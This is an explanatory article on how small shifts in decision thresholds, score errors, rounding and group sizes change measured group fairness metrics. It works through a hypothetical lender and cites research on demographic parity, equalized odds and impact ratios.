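# How small changes in classifier scores and decision thresholds alter measured fairness

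## What do group fairness metrics measure, and where does the threshold come in?

A group fairness metric is a number that compares how often a classifier selects members of different groups, or how often it errs on them. A classifier here is a program that uses people's records to sort them into two classes, such as those to approve for a loan and those to refuse. The groups are usually defined by characteristics that anti-discrimination law protects, such as race, sex or religion. An auditor calculates a rate for each group from a sample of cases, then takes the difference or ratio of the rates. A difference near zero or a ratio near one counts as fair by that metric.

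Nearly all of these rates describe yes-or-no decisions. Most classifiers, though, produce a score, and somebody has to decide where to cut it.

### From a score to a decision

The score is a number that the classifier gives to each person, often a predicted probability between 0 and 1. For a loan it might estimate the chance that the applicant will repay. The decision threshold is the cut-off at or above which a score leads to a positive decision, so with a threshold of 0.50 an applicant scoring 0.51 gets the loan and an applicant scoring 0.49 does not. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, write the decision as a rule with one free number: say yes when R > t, where R is the score and t the threshold. (Their rule requires a score strictly above t. The difference matters only for people whose score equals the threshold exactly.)

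The score does not determine the threshold t. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan derive the familiar threshold of 1/2 by assuming that wrongly accepting someone is exactly as bad as wrongly refusing someone. If the score is also the true probability of a good outcome, this threshold gives the fewest mistakes. Lenders rarely face equal costs, because they lose far more on a defaulted loan than they earn in interest on a repaid one. In the chapter's hypothetical example, a bad loan costs six times what a good loan returns. If p is the probability of repayment, the lender gains on average only when p × 1 exceeds (1 − p) × 6, which means p must be above 6/7, or about 0.86.

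A threshold can also be chosen to meet a target error rate rather than to reflect costs. In face recognition, where the score measures how alike two photographs are, researchers commonly choose the threshold that gives a fixed false match rate, which is the share of pairs showing different people that the system accepts as the same person. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) follows this practice. Two organisations can therefore use the same model with different thresholds, so a fairness figure applies only to a model at a particular threshold. The threshold in use, together with the selection and error rates it produces, is usually called the operating point.

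A system can apply one threshold to everybody or a separate one to each group. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* follows the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 for its main results. The standard recommends a single global threshold, with error rates computed separately for each group. Some earlier work in the field gave each group the threshold that maximised its own accuracy. The 2026 paper includes such figures for comparison but strongly discourages them, because they make a system look fairer than it is when everyone faces the same threshold. Hardt and colleagues use group-specific thresholds for a different purpose, to remove a gap they have already found. The lender in the next example uses one threshold for everybody.

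### The confusion matrix

For example, a lender might test its classifier on 1,200 applicants with a threshold of 0.50. Group A has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are creditworthy, and group B has 200, of whom 80 are creditworthy. The lender accepts 400 creditworthy and 100 uncreditworthy applicants from group A, and 60 creditworthy and 22 uncreditworthy applicants from group B.

Groups of such unequal size are common. The Federal Reserve credit data that Barocas and colleagues analyse cover 133,165 white borrowers and 7,906 Asian borrowers. Labelling borrowers "creditworthy" also requires deciding what counts as a bad outcome. In those data, it means falling 90 days or more behind on an account, or acquiring a public record item or a new collection agency account, within a set period. Someone else could reasonably choose a different definition.

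The example also assumes that the lender knows whether each of the 1,200 people would repay, including those it refused. Real lenders seldom know this, since a refused applicant has no loan to repay. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, warn that most of the useful statistical metrics require verified outcomes.

Given the outcomes, each applicant falls into one of four categories. A true positive is a creditworthy applicant whom the lender accepts, and a false positive is an accepted applicant who is not creditworthy. A false negative is a creditworthy applicant whom the lender refuses, and a true negative is a refused applicant who is not creditworthy. The table of these four counts is the confusion matrix, and a fairness audit needs one for each group.

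| | Creditworthy | Not creditworthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, accepted | 400 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 500 |
| Group A, refused | 100 (false negatives) | 400 (true negatives) | 500 |
| Group B, accepted | 60 (true positives) | 22 (false positives) | 82 |
| Group B, refused | 20 (false negatives) | 98 (true negatives) | 118 |

That makes eight counts for two groups. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) write six of the most popular group fairness metrics as formulas that use only those eight counts.

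Here, "positive" means the desirable outcome, a creditworthy applicant or an accepted application. People who build models to predict default often make default the positive class instead, so a false positive is a good customer whom the lender turned away. Barocas and colleagues call this reversal a frequent source of confusion, and a reader comparing two credit audits should first check which meaning each one uses.

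### Rates, gaps and ratios

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the positive decision. For group A it is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%, and for group B it is 82 out of 200, or 41%. The demographic parity gap is the difference between these rates, 9 percentage points, and "demographic parity" means a gap of zero. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, which for group B is 0.41 / 0.50 = 0.82. This is just above the 0.80 set by the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from US employment law. *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have selection rates and impact ratios calculated and to publish them.

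Selection rates are easy to compute because they don't depend on who was creditworthy. For the same reason, they count a loan to someone who will default the same as a loan to someone who will repay. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) says this implicitly assumes that a positive decision brings the same benefit or harm to both kinds of borrower.

The remaining rates also depend on the actual outcome. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier selects, TP / (TP + FN), where TP and FN are the counts of true positives and false negatives. It is 400/500 = 80% in group A and 60/80 = 75% in group B, a gap of 5 points. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative people whom the classifier selects, FP / (FP + TN). It is 100/500 = 20% in group A and 22/120 = 18.3% in group B, a gap of 1.7 points. Hardt and colleagues named a true positive rate gap of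 zero "equal opportunity" and gaps of zero in both rates "equalized odds". Because equalized odds involves two gaps, people who want one figure usually quote the larger, which is 5 points for the lender. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a widely used software toolkit, defines its equalized odds difference that way.

Precision is the share of people selected by the lender who are truly positive, TP / (TP + FP). Of the 500 people accepted from group A, 400 are creditworthy, so precision is 80%. Of the 82 accepted from group B, 60 are creditworthy, so precision is 73.2%. The precision gap is 6.8 percentage points, and a gap of zero is called predictive parity.

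| At threshold 0.50 | Group A | Group B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 41% | gap 9 points, impact ratio 0.82 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 75% | gap 5 points |
| False positive rate | 20% | 18.3% | gap 1.7 points |
| Precision | 80% | 73.2% | gap 6.8 points |

The gaps differ in size partly because they absorb different things. Write p for the share of a group that is creditworthy, 0.50 in group A and 0.40 in group B. Then

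selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

precision = TPR × p / (selection rate)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For group B the first line gives 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.183 × 0.60 = 0.41, as it should. Now suppose that half of group B had been creditworthy and the lender had kept the same true and false positive rates. Its selection rate would be 46.7%, and the demographic parity gap would shrink from 9 points to 3.3. Its precision would be 80.4%, slightly better than group A's. So the whole precision gap in this example, and more than half of the demographic parity gap, comes from the make-up of group B. The true and false positive rate gaps compare people with the same outcome, and the change in p leaves them where they were.

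Classifiers trained on real data can also satisfy some fairness metrics and fail others. Verma and Rubin trained a logistic regression classifier on the German Credit Dataset of 1,000 loan applicants and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. The classifier predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women. Among applicants whose credit was actually good, the rate was 86% for both sexes, and precision was nearly equal at 73% for men and 74% for women. But among applicants whose credit was bad, the classifier predicted good credit for 70% of the men and 55% of the women. Verma and Rubin therefore concluded that the classifier satisfied equal opportunity and predictive parity but not demographic parity or equalized odds.

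They also had to use their judgement to decide how large a difference is too large. They treated a three-point difference in overall accuracy as minor, but the six-point difference in selection rates as a failure. The lender's 5-point gap in true positive rates would fall between the two. Whether a classifier counts as "fair" therefore depends on the tolerance as well as the metric, and a small change in a gap close to the tolerance can change the verdict.

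Conventions for writing the gap vary too. Brzezinski and colleagues prefer differences to ratios because a difference always lies between −1 and 1 and is less prone to division by zero. The precision gap is still undefined if the lender accepts nobody from a group, because that group's precision then has a zero denominator. Brzezinski and colleagues also keep the sign of the difference, so a reader can tell which group has the higher rate. Fairlearn reports the distance between the highest and lowest selection rates, which extends easily to more than two groups. But it drops the sign, so a change from 3 points in favour of group A to 3 points in favour of group B would not show up.

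### Which metrics need a threshold

Every figure in the lender's table depends on the threshold because all eight counts do. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) defines independence, another name for demographic parity, as a property that a classifier satisfies "at a threshold". Scores that give parity at 0.50 may not give it at 0.55, because changing the threshold produces a different classifier with its own confusion matrices.

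Hardt and colleagues point out that equalized odds holds at any common threshold if a much stronger condition is met, namely that among people with the same outcome, scores have the same distribution in every group. The Federal Reserve credit data do not meet this condition because the score separates good borrowers from bad ones noticeably better among white people than among Black people.

Some metrics use the scores directly. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing method for clinical risk models, includes two of them alongside the equalized odds difference. One compares the groups' AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive person outscores a randomly chosen negative one. The other concerns calibration, which holds when, say, 70% of the people with a score of 0.70 turn out to be positive. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes calibration, which applies at every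 value of the score, from precision, which is computed over everyone above the threshold. Verma and Rubin also compare the average score among creditworthy applicants, which needs no threshold either. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, describes the threshold sweep, which computes threshold-based metrics across the full range of thresholds.

A metric that looks score-based can also contain a threshold. For hiring tools that score candidates, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of candidates in a category who score above the sample's median. The median is the threshold, even if no employer uses it to make decisions, and its value depends on who is in the sample.

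### Three sources of instability

Suppose the lender publishes its table, and an auditor who repeats the exercise a few months later gets different gaps. This can happen even if the lender hasn't changed how it treats either group. Someone may have adjusted the threshold slightly, or the scores may have shifted a little. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) lists varying thresholds among the causes of unstable fairness assessments. The lender may also have retrained the model by the same procedure but with a different random seed, data order or sample of training data. Retraining variation is the difference between the resulting models. Or the auditor may have drawn different applicants for the test. Sampling error is the part of a measured gap that is due to which people happened to be in the test sample. Hardt and colleagues set it aside on the ground that samples give very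 accurate estimates when groups and outcomes are reasonably well balanced. The lender's true positive rate for group B is based on 80 people, and *KAISEN* treats that number as the effective sample size, rather than the group's full 200.

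## Why can a tiny change in a threshold or a score move a fairness metric?

Under a threshold rule, the decision jumps from no to yes at the threshold. The lender refuses an applicant who scores 0.499 and lends to one who scores 0.501, although their estimated chances of repaying differ by only 0.2 percentage points. An applicant whose score falls from 0.90 to 0.60 still gets the loan. A flip is a change in the decision about one person that results from a small change in score, threshold or model. Only people whose scores start near the threshold can flip.

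This discontinuity also complicates statistical inference. In *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026) derive confidence intervals for fairness gaps in a population. When the gap is a difference in average probabilities, a standard correction deals with small errors in the estimated probabilities. For a difference in rates of yes-or-no decisions, they must also assume that few people lie near the threshold, where small errors can flip decisions. They call their assumptions demanding and did not verify them for the two real datasets they analysed, one on incomes and one on law students.

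A group's selection rate averages these jumps over all its members, so it moves in smaller steps when the group is larger. One flip changes group A's selection rate by 0.1 percentage points and group B's by 0.5. A flip can change group B's true positive rate by 1.25 points, because that rate counts only the group's 80 creditworthy applicants.

### The lender's threshold at 0.51

Suppose the lender raises its threshold from 0.50 to 0.51. Ten applicants in group A have scores of at least 0.50 but below 0.51, and five of them are creditworthy. Group B has five applicants in that range, four of them creditworthy. (If each of those five had an even chance of being creditworthy, at least four would be about 19% of the time, so this split is plausible.) These 15 applicants are now denied loans, and the other 1,185 decisions don't change.

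| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, A and B | 50% and 41% | 49% and 38.5% |
| Demographic parity gap | 9 points | 10.5 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.82 | 0.786 |
| True positive rate, A and B | 80% and 75% | 79% and 70% |
| True positive rate gap | 5 points | 9 points |
| False positive rate, A and B | 20% and 18.3% | 19% and 17.5% |
| False positive rate gap | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |

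By changing 1.25% of its decisions, the lender lowers the impact ratio below the four-fifths mark, nearly doubles the true positive rate gap, and slightly shrinks the false positive rate gap.

The jump can be even larger with fewer people. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example with four people, two in each group. The first group's scores are 0.35 and 0.55, and the second group's are 0.45 and 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5, one person in each group is selected, so the demographic parity gap is zero. At 0.6, only the person with 0.65 is selected, and the gap is 50 percentage points. (The paper prints the gap as 0.67, but its own formula gives 0.5.) Thresholds change for ordinary reasons. The paper mentions colleges, where the numbers of places and applicants differ from year to year, and doctors who adjust a diagnostic threshold for a patient's family history.

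### How fast the gap changes

The effect of a small threshold move depends on how many people in each group have scores near the threshold. To put this as a formula, let F_g(t) be the share of group g with scores below t, and let R_g(t) be the group's selection rate at threshold t. Everyone who isn't below the threshold gets the loan, so

R_g(t) = 1 − F_g(t)

and the demographic parity gap is

R_A(t) − R_B(t) = F_B(t) − F_A(t).

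Han and colleagues plot these cumulative shares for men and women in US employment data. The demographic parity gap at a threshold of 0.5 is the vertical distance between the two curves at 0.5.

If the scores are spread smoothly, F_g has a slope at t. This slope is the score density f_g(t), the share of the group per unit of score in the immediate neighbourhood of t. Differentiating the gap gives

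rate of change of the gap = f_B(t) − f_A(t).

When the lender raises the threshold, fewer people in both groups get loans. The gap in A's favour widens if the lender turns away a larger share of group B than of group A, even if it turns away fewer people from B. The lender turned away ten people from group A and five from group B, which is 1% of group A but 2.5% of group B, so the gap widened.

Dividing those shares by the width of the move, 0.01, gives densities of 1.0 for group A and 2.5 for group B. (A density can exceed 1 because it is a share per unit of score, and scores here range only from 0 to 1.) The rule then predicts that the gap changes by (2.5 − 1.0) × 0.01 = 0.015, or 1.5 points, from 9 to 10.5, as in the table. The prediction is exact because these densities are averages over the interval that the threshold crossed. A density estimated at a single point would give only an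 approximate prediction, which would be less accurate for larger moves.

The same derivation works for the true positive rate gap if F_g covers only the creditworthy members of each group. The densities for these members are 1.0 in group A (5 out of 500) and 5.0 in group B (4 out of 80), so the gap grows by 4 points. Among applicants who are not creditworthy, the densities are 1.0 and 0.83, so the false positive rate gap shrinks by 0.17 points.

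All of this concerns the signed gap, A minus B, and not the unsigned distance that Fairlearn reports.

### Flat and steep thresholds

A gap in selection rates can be steady at one threshold and change quickly at another, because its rate of change depends on the difference between the groups' score densities at the threshold. Suppose that scores in two other groups, C and D, follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a standard deviation of 0.10 and means of 0.55 and 0.45, respectively. At a threshold of 0.50, the densities are equal. The selection rates are 69.1% and 30.9%, a gap of 38.3 points, and raising the threshold to 0.51 changes the gap only to 38.1 points. At a threshold of 0.65, the density is 2.4 in group C and 0.5 in group D. The gap is 13.6 points, and raising the threshold by 0.01 cuts it to 11.8 points.

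The steadier of these gaps is also by far the larger, because a gap that varies smoothly with the threshold levels off at its peak, where the two density curves cross. An auditor who finds that a gap barely changes when the threshold moves slightly therefore knows that the figure is stable there, but not whether the gap is small.

The gap is zero at every threshold only if the two densities are the same everywhere. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) calls this goal "threshold invariant fairness". Equal average scores aren't enough. Han and colleagues trained a neural network with a penalty on the difference between men's and women's average scores. The averages were almost equal, but the density curves still differed, so the demographic parity gap still depended on the threshold.

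The densities also depend on the type of model. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn, shows this on simulated data. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, pushes most scores towards 0 or 1. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, produces peaks at about 0.2 and 0.9 and very few scores near the ends. If real applicants' scores had the same shapes, a threshold of 0.90 would fall where the random forest's scores are dense, while a threshold of 0.50 would fall where the naive Bayes scores are sparse. The effect of a 0.01 change in a score or threshold depends on how closely the nearby scores are packed, so it could differ considerably between two models that rank people in nearly the same order.

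### When everyone's scores shift together

Scores can also change while the threshold stays fixed. A supplier may update the model, or an employer may start reporting income in a different format. How much the gap moves depends on how large the score changes are and whether they are in the same direction.

If every score falls by 0.01, an applicant needs an old score of at least 0.51 to reach the threshold of 0.50, so the decisions are the same as those in the second column of the table. Shifting all scores by d has the same effect as moving the threshold by d in the opposite direction, ignoring scores that would fall below 0 or rise above 1. Both groups lose loans or both gain them, so part of the effect on the gap cancels.

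Rescaling can act as a threshold move even if it changes some scores more than others, as long as it keeps people in the same order and creates no new ties. Developers often rescale scores when they recalibrate a model. One common method, sigmoid calibration, fits an S-shaped curve to the old scores and, according to scikit-learn, preserves their ranking. If the curve turned an old score of 0.51 into 0.50 and the lender kept its threshold at 0.50, the demographic parity gap would rise to 10.5 points.

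### When one group's scores shift

A shift d in one group's scores changes that group's selection rate by about f_g(t) × d and leaves the other group's rate unchanged. If only group B's scores fall by 0.01, its selection rate drops by 2.5 × 0.01, from 41% to 38.5%, while group A's stays at 50%. The gap becomes 11.5 points and the impact ratio becomes 0.77. Group B loses the same five loans as in the common shift, but group A now loses none to offset them.

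If instead only group A's scores fell by 0.01, its selection rate would drop to 49% and the gap would narrow to 8 points. The same shift therefore changes the gap more when it affects the group with a larger share of its scores near the threshold. An input error can shift mainly one group's scores, for example if a credit file leaves out a type of account that group B's members hold more often.

### Small changes in any direction

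An auditor often knows only that scores are accurate to within some amount e, not whether each one is too high or too low. These errors can flip decisions only for people in the threshold band, meaning those whose scores lie within e of the threshold. Rudoler and colleagues use this fact in their proof.

Take e = 0.01, and suppose the densities just below 0.50 are the same as those just above it. Then the band contains 20 people from group A, ten on each side of the threshold, and ten people from group B, five on each side. The errors do the most to widen the gap if they lift all ten of group A's near misses over the threshold and push all five of group B's narrow passes under it. Group A's selection rate rises to 51% and group B's falls to 38.5%, which makes the gap 12.5 points. If the errors all go the other way, the rates are 49% and 43.5% and the gap is 5.5 points. The worst-case change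 is

(f_A(t) + f_B(t)) × e

or 3.5 points here. The densities add up because the groups move in opposite directions, whereas in a common shift one density offsets the other. So a gap can be perfectly flat with respect to the threshold, with f_A equal to f_B, and still be exposed to errors in the scores. At a threshold of 0.50, groups C and D have a density of about 3.5 each, so errors of 0.01 could move their 38-point gap by about 7 points, although moving the threshold by 0.01 changes it by only 0.2.

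*From Fragile to Certified* (2025), which audits fairness under changes in the population, constructs its worst case similarly. It moves points within a set distance of the decision boundary to the nearest place on the other side and leaves the rest unchanged. It measures distance between people's records rather than between their scores, which suits an audit of changes in the inputs.

In *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022) prove that when the model itself changes, the change in several group fairness measures, including demographic parity and equalized odds, cannot exceed the distance between the two models multiplied by a constant. They conclude that small variations can't make a model much more unfair, and that making it significantly fairer requires a substantial alteration. The constant can be large when some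 people's margins are small, so this result is compatible with the lender's experience. A person's margin is the lead of the correct class's score over the highest score of any other class. The constant averages the reciprocals of these margins over the people in each group, after multiplying each reciprocal by a number for how strongly that person's margin can respond to a change in the model. Other things equal, one applicant with a margin of 0.0001 adds as much to the average as a hundred applicants with margins of 0.01.

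The simplest form of the theorem requires this average to be finite, but it is infinite when scores are spread smoothly across the threshold, as the lender's seem to be. A tighter version in the same paper avoids the problem by replacing the reciprocal with an exponential. Mangold and colleagues also show that the decision for a person with a large enough margin cannot flip, and that their bound falls to zero if everyone has such a margin. Their result is therefore reassuring for classifiers that leave few people near the boundary, but only weakly reassuring for others.

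Random errors in scores usually move a fairness metric less than the worst case would. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) tested this for the precision gap between two synthetic groups. It added random errors to the scores, with a maximum size between 0.01 and 0.10, and ran 100 trials for each size. Each trial computed the best rule with equal precision from the disturbed scores, then tested that rule against the original ones. In theory the precision gap could reach twice the maximum error, but the observed gaps stayed within that limit and were typically well below it. The worst case is still the right figure for someone who wants a guarantee or suspects that errors run against one group.

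### Random noise

Now suppose each score has its own independent error, which is equally likely to raise or lower it. Some people near the threshold cross it in each direction. If the score density is flat around the threshold, the numbers crossing each way are equal on average, so the selection rate hardly changes.

A small difference remains if the density slopes. Write the disturbed score as S + η, where the error η has mean zero and variance σ². With an error of η, a person passes if S is at least t − η, so the new selection rate is the average of R_g(t − η). Expanding this around t gives

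R_g(t − η) ≈ R_g(t) + η f_g(t) − (η² / 2) f_g′(t)

where f_g′ is the slope of the density. The middle term averages to zero because the errors do, and η² averages to σ². Therefore

change in selection rate ≈ −(σ² / 2) × f_g′(t).

If the density of scores is falling at the threshold, more people sit just below it than just above it, so random noise in the scores raises the selection rate. Suppose group B's density falls by 0.1 for each 0.01 of score, a slope of −10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. The expected increase in group B's selection rate is 0.02² / 2 × 10 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. Shifting all of group B's scores by 0.02 would change the rate by about 5 percentage points.

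Gains and losses nearly cancel only in a large group. With normally distributed errors of this size, about four people in group B would gain a loan and about four would lose one. The two numbers would typically differ by two or three people, which changes the selection rate by a little over one percentage point. In a group of 20,000 with the same score density, the change would be about 0.1 points. In both groups, around 4% of people would get a different decision, which a stable selection rate doesn't show.

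Economists use the same approximation in studies of poverty, where the poverty line corresponds to the threshold. Chesher and Schluter (2002), in *Welfare Measurement and Measurement Error*, found that the approximate effect of errors in recorded income on measures of poverty and inequality depends on the variance of the errors and the distribution of income, but not on the shape of the error distribution. Likewise, an auditor who can estimate how noisy a score is can roughly estimate the second-order effect without knowing whether the noise is normally distributed.

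*Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (Fioretto, Tran and Van Hentenryck, 2021) derives a similar term, half the variance times the curvature, for differential privacy, in which statistical agencies add random noise to published data to protect individuals. Under a smooth formula that divides school funding among districts, zero-mean noise typically gives small districts too much and large ones too little, by up to 42,000 dollars in New York. A straight-line formula has no curvature, so the noise does no harm on average. The paper also examines a US rule that uses fixed cut-offs on census counts to determine which places must offer voting materials in a minority language. The risk of a wrong decision is strongly related to how close a place lies to a cut-off, and for a simple threshold rule it can approach one half.

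Noise can also favour the group with noisier scores. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) analyses a decision maker who selects a fixed share of candidates by estimated quality and ignores group membership. The group with the noisier estimates has the higher selection rate when the share is below one half and the lower rate when it is above. This follows from the slope term. The density of bell-shaped scores slopes down above the middle and up below it, so noise raises the selection rate at a high cut-off and lowers it at a low one. When the share is exactly one half, the slope at the cut-off is zero and neither group gains.

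### Coarse scores and ties

The density rule assumes that scores are spread smoothly. But many real scores take only a few values, so a large share of a group can score exactly at the threshold. Selecting everyone who scores at or above the threshold, instead of only those above it, then raises the group's selection rate by that share.

Both versions are in common use. Han and colleagues define a positive decision as a score of at least t, while scikit-learn's default, as described in *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, is a probability greater than 0.5. This lender has used "at least" throughout, and with fine-grained scores the choice would make no noticeable difference.

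Now suppose the lender rounds its scores to one decimal place, and the densities of 1.0 and 2.5 hold from 0.45 to 0.55. Everyone in that range gets a score of 0.5, which puts 100 people from group A and 50 from group B on the threshold. If the lender accepts scores of at least 0.5, it selects 55% of group A and 53.5% of group B, a gap of 1.5 points and an impact ratio of 0.97. If it accepts only scores above 0.5, it selects 45% and 28.5%, a gap of 16.5 points and an impact ratio of 0.63. Changing ">=" to ">" in the program is therefore enough to move the lender from near-parity to a clear failure of the four-fifths rule. Rounding to two decimals instead would leave ten people from group A and five from group B on the threshold, and the same change would move the gap by 1.5 points.

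Decile scores rank people from 1 to 10 by tenths of a reference population, so even the smallest threshold change is large. Raising the threshold by one excludes about another tenth of that population, which may include a larger share of one group than of another. If 8% of one group and 14% of another have a score of 5, changing the threshold from "5 or more" to "6 or more" changes the demographic parity gap by 6 percentage points.

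Criminal courts in the United States often see even coarser scores. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) reports that designers of risk assessment tools convert probabilities of reoffending into levels such as low, medium and high, supposedly to help practitioners interpret them. Some states, including Kentucky, require practitioners to form such groups. The paper finds little evidence that the levels lead to better-informed decisions, and it warns that ad hoc groupings make systems inconsistent with one another.

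Scores grouped into categories still have an underlying threshold. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that applying a cut-off to binned probabilities is the same as applying one to the original probabilities at the edge of a bin. If a judge detains everyone in the "high" category, whoever set the boundary between "medium" and "high" set the threshold, perhaps long before the judge's decision. The paper also shows that a designer could hide discrimination by drawing the boundaries in different places for different groups, while the scores still look well calibrated.

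When a group has only a few distinct scores, moving the threshold can change who is selected only if it reaches or crosses one of them. In the synthetic data of *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, the first group has five distinct scores and the second has three. A common threshold of 0.75 selects the 15% of the first group who score 0.9 and the 40% of the second group who score 0.85. Raising the threshold to 0.80 or 0.84 changes nothing. At 0.85, an "at least" rule still selects 40% of the second group, but an "above" rule selects none of it, which turns a 25-point gap in selection rates in favour of the second group into a 15-point gap in favour of the first.

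Decision trees produce many tied scores. A tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort people into final groups, called leaves. It usually gives everyone in a leaf the same score, which is the share of positive cases among the training examples in that leaf. If 20 of 40 past borrowers in a leaf repaid, every new applicant in that leaf scores 0.50 and the lender accepts them all. If one of those 20 had defaulted, the score would be 19/40 = 0.475 and the lender would refuse them all. If the leaf held 30 applicants from group A and 20 from group B, that one default would move the demographic parity gap by 7 points.

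Recalibration can introduce ties into scores that had none. Isotonic calibration, the main alternative to the sigmoid method, fits a rising step function to the old scores, and people on the same step receive the same new score. scikit-learn recommends it when there are more than about 1,000 examples to fit, because it can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores. It suggests the sigmoid method when the ranking must be strictly preserved. A developer who switches from sigmoid to isotonic calibration for more accurate probabilities may give everyone on one step a score exactly at the lender's threshold.

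## Why do some metrics react more than others?

The density of scores near the threshold determines how many decisions flip when the threshold moves. How much each flip changes a metric depends mainly on how many people the metric averages over. Suppose the lender refuses one applicant from group B it had previously accepted.

| Figure for group B | Denominator | Effect of one flip |
|---|---|---|
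| Selection rate | 200 applicants | 0.5 points |
| True positive rate | 80 creditworthy applicants | 1.25 points if the applicant is creditworthy, otherwise none |
| False positive rate | 120 uncreditworthy applicants | 0.83 points if the applicant is not creditworthy, otherwise none |
| Precision | 82 accepted applicants | down 0.33 points if the applicant is creditworthy, up 0.90 if not |
| Impact ratio | group A's selection rate, 0.50 | 0.01 |

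### Small denominators

*Fairness vs Performance* describes metrics like these as averages over everyone in a group, over people with the same outcome, or over people who received the same decision. One flip changes a selection rate or an error rate by one divided by the number of people in the average, so a metric that covers only people with a rare outcome moves in large jumps. If only 8 of group B's 200 applicants were creditworthy, one flip would change the true positive rate by 12.5 points. The rate could be 75% or 87.5% but nothing in between, so it would always differ from group A's 80% by at least 5 points.

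In a large group the jumps are too small to matter, but a rare outcome can still make an error rate sensitive. Let q be the share of truly positive people among those whose scores lie at the threshold, and p their share of the whole group. For a small rise in the threshold, the selection rate falls at the rate f, the score density. The error rates fall at

true positive rate: f × q / p

false positive rate: f × (1 − q) / (1 − p)

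For group B this gives 2.5 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 5.0 and 2.5 × 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.83, the same densities as before. If the score is an accurate probability, q equals the threshold. In that case, for a disease that affects 5% of a group, the true positive rate at a threshold of 0.50 changes ten times as fast as the selection rate (0.50 / 0.05 = 10), regardless of how many patients are in the test set.

Small groups can also mislead researchers who compare fairness methods. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a method that gives each group its own threshold. The study measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest selection rates and set no minimum group size. One of its datasets had six racial groups, and comparing many groups also increases the largest gap. Among 14 combinations of model and dataset with a large initial gap, the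 method reduced the gap in nine. It also reduced the gap in the other five when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on separate data.

The true positive rate is undefined for a group with no truly positive people in the sample, and the false positive rate is undefined for a group with no truly negative ones. An auditor can check for both before anyone picks a threshold. Undefined precision is harder to guard against, because raising the threshold can leave nobody in a group selected. Suppose the lender accepts one applicant from group B at a threshold of 0.90, who is creditworthy, and none at 0.91. The group's precision goes from 100% to undefined. If the auditor's software records the missing value as 0, precision appears to fall from 100% to 0%. If the software leaves the group out, the precision gap disappears from the results. The impact ratio is undefined only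 if the lender selects nobody from any group.

### Differences and ratios

The impact ratio R_B / R_A has both selection rates in it, so it responds to a threshold move differently from the gap. Its logarithm changes at the rate

f_A / R_A − f_B / R_B

where each term is the share of a group's selected members who drop out per unit of threshold. For the lender the terms are 1.0 / 0.50 = 2.0 and 2.5 / 0.41 = 6.1. Raising the threshold by 0.01 therefore lowers the ratio by about 4%, from 0.82 to 0.786.

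The same densities move the ratio more when few people are selected, because the selection rates are in the denominators. Suppose the lender accepted only 20 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 2 of the 200 in group B. The selection rates would be 2% and 1%, so the gap would be 1 percentage point and the ratio would be 0.5. One more acceptance in group B would raise the ratio to 0.75, and another would raise it to 1. Each would narrow the gap by half a percentage point.

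The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. Selection rates of 2% and 1% have a ratio of 0.5, but the corresponding rejection rates, 98% and 99%, have a ratio of 0.99. The difference is 1 percentage point in both cases.

The same threshold change can move two groups closer to parity by one measure and further from it by the other. For groups C and D, whose score distributions are bell-shaped, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.66 cuts the gap between their selection rates from 13.6 percentage points to 11.8, but it also lowers the ratio of D's selection rate to C's from 0.143 to 0.132.

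In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) argues for comparing groups by ratios rather than differences. Error rates of 51% and 50% differ by one point, and so do rates of 2% and 1%, but in the second case one group's risk is twice the other's. The four-fifths rule and the relative risks that epidemiologists report are also ratios. A difference can also shrink just because a model improves for everyone. If an update cuts one group's error rate from 20% to 8% and the other's from 10% to 3%, the gap halves to 5 points while the ratio rises from 2 to 2.7.

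Than acknowledges that "negligible fluctuations" can dominate the ratio when both rates are tiny, and one of its theorems sets a floor on the denominator. With a floor of 5%, rates of 2% and 1% give 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4. The result would still be 0.4 if the lower rate doubled. The floor makes the measure more stable, but when the rate in the denominator is below the floor, a value of 1 no longer means that the groups are equal.

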